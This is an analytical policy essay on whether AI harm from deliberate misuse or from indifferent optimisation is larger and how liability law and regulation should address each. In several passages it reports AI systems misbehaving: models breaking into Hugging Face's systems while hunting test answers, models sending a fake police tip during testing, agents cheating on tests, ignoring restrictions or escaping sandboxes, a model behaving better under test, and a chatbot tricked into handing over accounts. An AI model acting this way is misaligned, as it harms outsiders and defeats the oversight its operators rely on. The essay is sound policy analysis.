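Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a harm that is hard to classify as misuse or misalignment even when everyone's wishes are known. Bob can buy an AI strategy planner that will make his struggling company thrive, but he suspects that if enough businesses buy one, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it, and the systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful.

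This case looks like misalignment because the AI's strange values won, but it also looks like misuse because Bob chose the AI knowingly. It could be an accident as well, since whoever left the decision to people like Bob may have made a mistake. Grace argues that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than a rare exception, much as businesses keep using petrol vehicles while their owners believe in climate change.

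Bob is indifferent under the removal test, because he would happily have the profits without the ruined future. The company frameworks would probably miss him. He isn't a terrorist or a hacker, and his AI openly does what he bought it to do, so no classifier would block it and no monitor would find sabotage. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) adds a third category to intentional and unintentional harms, "inappropriate deployments". It covers immature systems and users who misunderstand what a system can do, but Bob's system works and he understands it. Only a rule about how much of the economy such systems may run would stop him, and no single developer can make that rule.

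### Coalitions of people and AIs

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AI systems become agents, people who misuse them will mostly tell them to do something on their own. After that first instruction, the AI's behavior may look the same as that of an agent that started unprompted.

Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring a model and monitoring its users require many of the same tools. A model that suddenly stops behaving well resembles one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. An AI that sends another AI a message to make it misbehave acts much like a human who tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 supports this argument, since it looks for data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, which an investigator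 can recognize without knowing who intended them.

Ngo thinks that who is involved matters more for policy than whether a harm counts as misuse or misalignment. The risk of terrorists getting biological weapons is a reason to keep powerful models secret. If the main danger is the weapons programme of a government that will have such models anyway, releasing them openly might help everyone else defend themselves. Ngo therefore wants policymakers to look for "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs trying to gain power illegitimately, without asking whether the people or the AIs are in charge.

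Ngo's scheme works well for the spies who used Claude in 2025, or for a general with an army of obedient agents. It works less well for choosing a remedy. Anthropic could close the spies' accounts, but closing accounts would not have stopped OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was the user. Those models were looking for the answers to a test, and the video feed maximizes minutes watched. Neither was trying to gain power, so a company that adopted the scheme would still need separate rules for software that does harm while pursuing another goal.

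## Which kind of harm is larger so far, and can it be measured?

Nobody knows whether indifferent optimization or deliberate targeting has hurt more people so far, though a government deciding where to put its effort would want to know. Public databases put the deliberate share of reported AI incidents at between two fifths and a half, but they count incidents rather than people harmed, and most of their reports come from the news.

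### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI and groups all the reports of one event into a single entry. Its website lists 416 of 988 entries as intentional (42 per cent), 560 as unintentional (57 per cent) and 12 as unclear. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project, tracks 1,600 entries from the same database, about half of them intentional. The larger set probably includes more recent events, and the project found that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Language models sorted the tracker's entries, and *How is AI harming us?*, the project's introduction to the tracker, says the team hasn't completed a systematic study of the sorting's accuracy.

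Scams and fake videos account for much of the rise in incidents. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports that incidents involving malicious users have increased eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake videos have appeared in more incidents than self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation software combined. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the overall rise partly reflects closer attention from journalists.

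Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, in *Whose Risks Count?* They pooled three databases and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 3,828 (43 per cent) fell under "malicious actors and misuse", which covers fraud, cyberattacks, weapons, propaganda and mass surveillance.

That category misses some deliberate harm. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them other people's Instagram accounts, but this counts as a security failure because the AI was what they attacked. The label can also depend on what journalists find out. A fake political video counts as malicious if a campaign or a state is known to have made it, but as false information if nobody has identified its maker.

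Allmendinger and colleagues also labelled each incident by whether the harm came from the use the provider intended or from misuse. They released the labels with their data, but the paper doesn't give totals. Totals wouldn't settle which kind of harm is larger, because misuse is different from deliberate targeting. A schoolboy who uses an undressing app on a classmate's photograph is targeting someone, but he is using the app as its provider intended. A driver who falls asleep with driver assistance switched on is misusing it without wanting to hurt anyone.

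### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the filings from before and after the event. In their filings, companies named the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures (errors, false answers and security holes) but only 2 per cent of social system harms (disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power).

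Alphabet's filings warn investors about some kinds of harm and omit others. In November 2024, the Gemini chatbot made by its subsidiary Google told a student to die, and Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful content. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet's filings didn't name that type of risk before or afterwards.

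The likely explanation is money, since a crash can lead to a lawsuit or a recall, while damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the gap could reflect how many types of risk each company disclosed. When they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, filings would have named 29 per cent of social system harms in advance, compared with the real figure of 1 per cent. The size of the gap depends on how finely they divide the risks. With seven categories instead of 24, filings missed 58 per cent of social system harms rather than 98 per cent, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about the whole information ecosystem.

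Who bears the loss explains the gap between 67 and 2 per cent better than whether the harm was deliberate. The figures don't compare indifferent with deliberate harm, because social system harms include disinformation campaigns and system failures include attacks by hackers. Fraud is also deliberate, yet filings never named the risk in 42 per cent of fraud incidents, probably because scams take money from their victims and usually not from the platforms that carry them.

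Filings are also a poor sample of AI harm. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43 per cent of all the incidents but only 8 per cent of those that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings. For 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents, the reports named no organization that had supplied or used the AI, so there were no filings to check.

### Counting risks on paper

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,612 risks described in 65 documents and codes most of them by intent. Intentional and unintentional risks were almost equally common, at 34 and 35 per cent, and the other 31 per cent were unclear or both. The most common combination was a person deliberately causing harm with a system already in use (18 per cent), followed by an AI unintentionally causing harm after its release (15 per cent). The March 2026 version (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues,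 2026) has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

The percentages are based on descriptions of risks, not events, so a disaster that has never happened counts as much as a scam that happens every day, and a risk that ten documents describe can count ten times. They are evidence of what experts worry about, and suggest that experts haven't neglected either kind of harm.

Another problem is that the repository counts a risk as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". Read literally, this definition makes the video company's harm to teenagers unintentional in January and intentional by June, when the managers expected it, though they were indifferent throughout. The AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker use the same scheme, so the shares they report as intentional may include some harm that companies foresaw but didn't want.

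### Who complains and who keeps records

The grandmother who sent $5,000 to a voice-cloning fraudster will probably discover she lost it. She can call the police, who record a crime, and a journalist can interview her. A girl who develops an eating disorder after weeks of dieting clips can't tell whether she would have developed one anyway. The women who never saw Facebook's careers ad didn't know it existed. The last two kinds of harm may show up only when someone compares large groups of people.

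The groups may have to be very large. Suppose 1 per cent of people would develop an eating disorder in a given year without the feed, and the feed raises this to 1.01 per cent, or one extra case per 10,000 people. Researchers would need about 15 million people with the feed and 15 million without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An experiment with 23,000 people, the size of Facebook's in 2020, would produce at most two extra cases.

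Detecting the harm is much easier for someone who knows which users to study, such as a company with the viewing data. If all the extra cases occur among a million anxious teenagers, and the feed raises their rate from 5 to 6 per cent, a study with about 8,000 of them in each group would be enough to detect the increase.

News coverage also favours sudden events over gradual ones. Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, told Booth that losses of privacy and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall". Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

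Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how many people each one harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuing episode as one incident, so Gemini's message to one student counts the same as several Turkish news outlets losing most of their traffic. Under that rule, all of Grok's sexualized images could also count as one incident.

Some biases may instead understate the deliberate share. Many fraud victims are too embarrassed to report what happened, and some never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Atherton calls all the reporting so far "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". The developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023, often because a report names the platform that carried a scam but not the tool used to make it.

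Editors can also get intent wrong. Chocron and colleagues point out that nothing in the attack on Hugging Face gave the company a standard way to identify OpenAI as the source. Until OpenAI came forward, an editor could reasonably have attributed the break-in to criminals. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

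### An invented comparison

In this example with invented numbers, every victim suffers equally. A video feed seriously harms one in 10,000 of its 100 million users. In the same year, 200 attackers use AI to harm 20 people each.

| | Feed | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Database entries if journalists report everything | 1 | 200 |

The attacks account for 200 times as many entries as the feed, but the feed harms 2.5 times as many people (10,000 against 4,000). Someone who thinks the attacks matter more must therefore give each intended harm more than 2.5 times the weight of an unintended one.

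The break-even weight depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. It falls to 1.25 if the attackers harmed 8,000 people, half of whom told no one. It rises to 5 if each of the feed's victims suffers twice as much as each of the attackers' victims.

People may give intentional harm extra weight without noticing. In the water-shortage experiment, those who thought the harm was intentional guessed a total about 1.86 times as high as the others did. An error of that size wouldn't change which harm seems larger here, but it would if the feed harmed 7,000 people, because the 4,000 victims of attacks would seem like about 7,400.

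### Adding a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose there is also a one-in-100,000 chance that an attacker uses AI to cause a pandemic that kills a billion people that year. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000, or 10,000. If a death counts the same as any other serious harm, the attackers' total rises from 4,000 to 14,000, which exceeds the feed's 10,000.

If a system pursuing an indifferent objective has the same one-in-100,000 chance of killing a billion people, the effect is the opposite, because the indifferent total rises to 20,000 expected deaths, against 4,000 for the attackers. If either chance is one in 1,000, it adds a million expected deaths, and the 14,000 victims in the original comparison hardly affect the result.

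The historical record can't show which of these probabilities is right. No AI incident has killed a billion people in the ten years or so that the databases cover, but even if the chance had been 26 per cent every year, there would still have been about a one-in-20 chance of ten years without such an incident. So the record is weak evidence even against a very high risk, and practically useless for telling one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. The AI systems of 2016 were also much less capable than today's, which makes the record even less reassuring than this calculation suggests.

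The kind of harm that has been larger so far is therefore not necessarily the greater danger. More complete records could show which has been larger, but to decide which is more dangerous, people have to rely mostly on judgement and on tests of what AI systems and their users can do.

### What data would help

The most useful change would be to record how many people each incident harmed, how badly, and how many were exposed. For feeds and chatbots, companies would have to supply much of that information, ideally by comparing users who had a feature with similar users who didn't. For fraud, governments could add questions about AI to crime surveys, which sample people at random and so include victims who never called the police.

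Databases could also record intent separately for the developer, the deployer and the user, along with what each knew and when. That would distinguish the video company in January from the same company in June. Allmendinger and colleagues already label who misused a system, so researchers could start from their data.

Recording near misses would help measure the risk of catastrophes, because near misses are more common. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. A reporting system using that definition would record an agent that gets out of its sandbox and stops by itself, as well as a failed attempt to make a weapon with a chatbot's help.

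Companies seldom volunteer such information. They reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities, and the AI Act doesn't require them to tell the public. There is some evidence that publication changes behaviour. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings.

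## Does harm from indifferent AI need rules of its own?

Harm from indifferent AI probably doesn't need its own liability law, because one duty of care can cover both misuse and misalignment. It does need rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, because punishment can't deter software and often only the developer can see that something is going wrong. Some proposals in Congress would extend liability, and one would let officials intervene early.

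### Attackers, owners and copies

Attackers react to defences. If banks start warning customers about fake calls from grandsons in jail, the voice-cloning fraudster can pretend to be a doctor instead. He also wants to avoid prison, so he may stop if arrest becomes more likely.

Prison can't deter the video company's ranking software, but the threat of a large court judgment can lead the company to change the software overnight. One correction protects every viewer, whereas arresting one fraudster leaves the others at work. A flaw also does damage wherever the software runs. Suppose an AI agent does something destructive in one task in a million, and its copies carry out 100 million tasks a day. They will do about 100 destructive things a day until the developer completely fixes the flaw.

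The contrast has limits. Attackers also benefit from uniformity, because a trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards works on every copy. And software can get around a fix without anyone wanting it to. If the video company removes clips about dieting, a ranker that maximizes viewing time may instead show the same teenagers clips about "clean eating" that hold them just as long.

The table shows how well eight policy tools work against each kind of harm.

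| Tool | Deliberate targeting | Indifferent optimization |
|---|---|---|
| User bans | Stop an attacker until he opens another account | Little use, unless a careless user is the problem |
| Criminal law | Works if police can identify and arrest the attacker | Works only if some person was reckless or worse, for most serious crimes |
| Access limits | Keep a model from attackers who can't steal it or find a substitute | Reduce the number of copies at work, but not the danger inside the company |
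| Pre-release testing | Shows how much a model would help an attacker | Finds flaws, unless the model behaves better in tests |
| Incident reporting | Warns other companies about the same attacker | Can expose a flaw in every copy |
| Strict liability | Can make a developer pay for an attacker's crime, if the law covers misuse | Makes the owner pay, if victims can trace the harm |
| Insurance | Can pay victims when the attacker has no money | Puts a price on the risk, if the owner is liable |
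| Shutdown powers | Stop agents on a company's servers, but not downloaded copies | Stop every copy the company controls, if someone notices in time |

Only user bans and criminal law depend heavily on finding a person at fault. The other tools work at least partly against both kinds of harm, but some depend on each other. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, warns that insurance without liability won't make AI companies bear the costs they impose. An insurer charges for losses that its customer might have to pay. If the law leaves a loss with the victims, the company has no reason to insure against it.

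### The case for separate rules

The simplest argument for separate rules is that an indifferent system may leave nobody to punish. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. A person who knowingly did that could face charges. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being held responsible under current law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

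That is a good argument for making owners liable, but not for a separate system of rules. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that liability gives a company a financial reason to find risks and build protections before release. That incentive can influence the owner even if the software can't respond to it.

Negligence law may still be too weak. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether it is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. A company that took reasonable care would then owe its victims nothing. Strict liability would require the company to compensate them anyway, and legislators could apply it to all dangerous AI without asking whether a person or the software initiated the harm.

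Some losses are also too large for any court to compensate. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls these harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, disasters that would stop the courts from working, and disasters that no insurer could cover, such as one that kills a million people. But a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could cause the same losses. This is a reason for special rules on catastrophic risks, whoever or whatever causes them.

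The best argument for separate rules is that the developer may be the only one who can see the warning signs. Fraud leaves evidence with victims, banks and the police, but when an AI agent cheats on a test or ignores a restriction, the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. A rule enforced only after a complaint will miss such behaviour, so developers should have to watch for it and report it.

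The US government has begun to demand incident reports from AI developers. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). A statute would define what counts as an incident and set out the consequences of hiding one. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

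### The case for one set of rules

Whether a company is careless about criminals, its own software or both, courts can ask if it took reasonable precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues that this standard is flexible enough for small companies, since a court wouldn't expect a start-up to do everything a large company does.

Under a single duty covering both kinds of harm, a company must also count all the harm a safeguard would prevent. Suppose a $1 million monitoring system would prevent expected losses of $400,000 from attackers who misuse a company's agents and $700,000 from agents that misbehave unprompted. Under the Hand formula, neither benefit alone justifies the cost, but together they come to $1.1 million, so the company should buy the system. A regulator responsible for only one of the risks would wrongly let the company go without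 it.

Separate categories also encourage people to argue about which one they belong in. If misalignment carried lighter penalties than misuse, a criminal could tell an agent to make money, let it choose the method, and then blame it for hacking a bank. Jurors might believe him, since people in Carro and Lagnado's experiments blamed the user much less when the AI chose the crime. Developers would describe more accidents as misuse if misuse carried lighter penalties for them. *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes ruling out the defence that a model "acted on its own" or seemed to have intent.

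The law may need as much improvement for deliberate attacks as for indifferent systems. In a statement to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) listed weak deterrence of malicious and criminal misuse as its first problem with existing liability law. The SCAM Act, a bill in Congress, would address part of that problem by prohibiting platforms from showing fraudulent ads for money unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill as introduced in August.

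The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to deal with agents. The administration therefore has a reason to support at least some new legislation if it wants to rely on liability.

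### Resilience and ordinary regulation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage when something goes wrong, rather than restricting who can have powerful models.

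"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a model often can't tell whether it is being misused. A persuasive email could be marketing or fraud, and the conversation usually doesn't show which. The paper therefore argues that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in email filters and banks' payment checks. On misalignment, it argues that businesses give a system more control only after it has worked in less risky settings, so a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail there and never get control of anything important.

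The 2026 break-ins count against the second argument because OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was limited, and that stronger security at Hugging Face would have helped against criminals as well as OpenAI's models.

Resilience works less well for the video feed because a parent can't easily protect her daughter from a product that is working as its owner designed it, the way a company can secure its servers against intruders. Ordinary product safety law suits that case better, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to ordinary regulation.

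Narayanan and Kapoor expect that businesses and governments can always keep control of AI, but their strongest critics reject this premise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that once someone releases a powerful enough system with the goal of disempowering humanity, society will have little influence over what follows. If AI can become that powerful, resilience comes too late. But special rules for misalignment would mostly waste money and concentrate AI in a few companies if businesses and governments can always keep control. Past incidents can't settle this, so a government should probably favour measures that would be useful either way, such as better cybersecurity, audits and incident reports.

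### Can better alignment help criminals?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that reducing misalignment can increase misuse of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that is much better than people at practically all intellectual work. An AGI with the wrong goals might seize power, but if it ignored orders, it would be useless to a would-be dictator who needed it to carry out a long plan. Making the AGI obedient removes that obstacle to misuse.

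They don't think this follows from the meaning of alignment. If an AI gave proper weight to everybody's interests, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. The problem comes from developers' training methods. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more helpful and honest, which also makes it better at explaining how to produce a poison. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove them.

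A model that keeps the goals its developer had last year may become misaligned as the developer's goals change. If it instead updates its goals to match the developer's, it avoids that problem but would also serve a dictator who took over the company.

A simple calculation shows when greater obedience does more harm than good. Suppose users give a model 100,000 tasks, 100 of which are crimes. Each crime the model carries out hurts one person, and one in every 100 failures to follow an honest instruction hurts somebody.

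| | Follows 90% of instructions | Follows 99% of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People hurt by failures on honest tasks | 100 | 10 |
| People hurt by crimes | 90 | 99 |
| Total | 190 | 109 |

The more obedient model helps criminals more, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung predict, but it hurts fewer people overall. That advantage disappears if about one task in 100 is a crime, or about one in 1,000 if each crime hurts ten people.

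Their argument is stronger for long plans. If a crime takes 20 steps and the model has to get each one right, the 90 per cent model succeeds about 12 per cent of the time and the 99 per cent model about 82 per cent. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make a model much more dangerous when it helps with a crime.

The calculation leaves out refusals. If the more obedient model also refused nine out of ten crimes, it would hurt about 20 people in the original example instead of 109. So developers should train a model to follow legitimate instructions reliably, not simply to obey whoever is using it. But refusals have to withstand determined attacks, and they offer little protection against the developer's own staff. A model that accessed only the systems its operator had listed would not have broken into Hugging Face, but it might have been very useful to the spies who used Claude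 in 2025.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that governance is often a better investment than alignment research alone, because it can reduce both risks at once. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, checking customers' identities, requiring outside risk assessments before release and clarifying liability. They don't claim that every policy does this. For example, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets independent researchers study its safety but also lets criminals remove its safeguards.

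### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main tool for governing AI. He was replying to three researchers who thought it should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. He reasons that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI while outsiders bear most of the risk, and that making developers pay for the harm corrects this directly.

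In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, which he compares to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American courts already impose strict liability for those activities, and they could extend it to advanced AI without waiting for legislators.

Strict liability alone wouldn't deter a disaster that bankrupts the company, so Weil would add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. He wouldn't require malice or recklessness, because the damages are meant to make the developer pay for the risk it took rather than to punish a bad motive.

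Suppose a flaw gives an AI agent a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The possible loss is $10 trillion, and the expected loss is $100 million. The same flaw has a one-in-100 chance of causing a minor accident that costs $5 million. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident, the developer's expected liability rises by 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million. The developer then has a reason to spend up to about that much on preventing the catastrophe.

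This is a clever way to charge for a disaster before it happens, but the size of the award depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000, the award for the same $5 million accident would be $1 trillion. Companies would also have a strong incentive to hide the small accidents that regulators need to hear about. And the method works only if minor accidents come first, so courts would have nothing to act on if a misaligned system behaved well until it could do serious damage.

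The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the $10 billion award would be 2,000 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury can't use them to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by charging developers for the risk in advance, but regulators would still have to estimate that risk.

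Even Weil (2024) accepts, in *The limits of liability*, that liability isn't an effective way to provide public goods. For example, if one developer discovers a better way to inspect models for hidden goals, the discovery also helps protect people from other developers' models. But the developer avoids only its own lawsuits, so it will spend too little on such research unless governments or donors help pay for it.

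### Three proposals in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under several standards of fault. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025 under the formal title *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

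A victim could win by proving that a developer took too little care over a product's design or warnings, or broke an express promise about it. She could also win by showing that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken "all possible care". The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by saying that it never designed the software to behave that way.

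The strict liability provision covers products that are dangerous when people use or misuse them "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". That would help both the teenagers and the grandmother. The bill includes financial loss, so she could sue the developer of the voice generator for her $5,000, but she would have to show that the product was defective and not merely useful to criminals.

The bill treats intentional misuse less sensibly. Someone who misuses an AI product can be liable as if he were its developer, but only if the misuse is contrary to the product's intended use. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate with an app built for that purpose would escape this provision, though the app's developer might not. Other laws could still apply to the boy.

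Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings appear to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. It also notes that the bill creates no separate claim for manufacturing defects. That omission may not matter much if courts treat unexpected behaviour as a design problem.

The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) is less advanced. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

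That standard suits Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it. Under it, Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove that the sandbox was inadequate. But the draft is about agents, so it probably wouldn't help teenagers harmed by a video feed. The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking agents is narrower still and depends more on fault.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone is at fault. Its orders could range from slowing a model down to shutting it off completely. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to comply, report certain incidents and preserve records for investigators. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, and it too will lapse in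 January unless Congress passes it.

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Disobeying a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the $500 million threshold would lose a year's revenue from those systems in 25 days.

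Shutdown orders should ignore fault, because officials facing an agent that is spreading through hospital computers shouldn't have to find out whether a criminal sent it before stopping it. But an order is useful only if someone knows which model to stop. OpenAI took ten days to say publicly that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and better monitoring would probably have helped more than a faster order. The power to order shutdowns is also dangerous, because a hostile official or a hacker could use it to cut off services that hospitals need.

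### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act already has a rule that covers harmful results whether or not they were intended. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

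A company that sold a romance-scam agent would have the forbidden objective. The customer-retention agent that learned to send guilt-laden messages is harder to classify, because its operator only wanted fewer cancellations, but the messages could still have the forbidden effect. According to the Act's preamble, a company needn't have intended significant harm. But the operator could cite the word "purposefully" to argue that nobody chose a manipulative technique, so motive can still matter even though the rule also covers effects.

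A second ban in Article 5 fits the video feed better. It forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't contain the word "purposefully", so a regulator could argue that the feed exploits teenagers' vulnerability even though its software has never received their ages and the company only wanted them to keep watching.

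The regulator would still have to prove that the feed changed what the teenagers did and wasn't just showing them what they already wanted. Internal messages might prove an objective, but proving that effect would probably require the company's viewing data.
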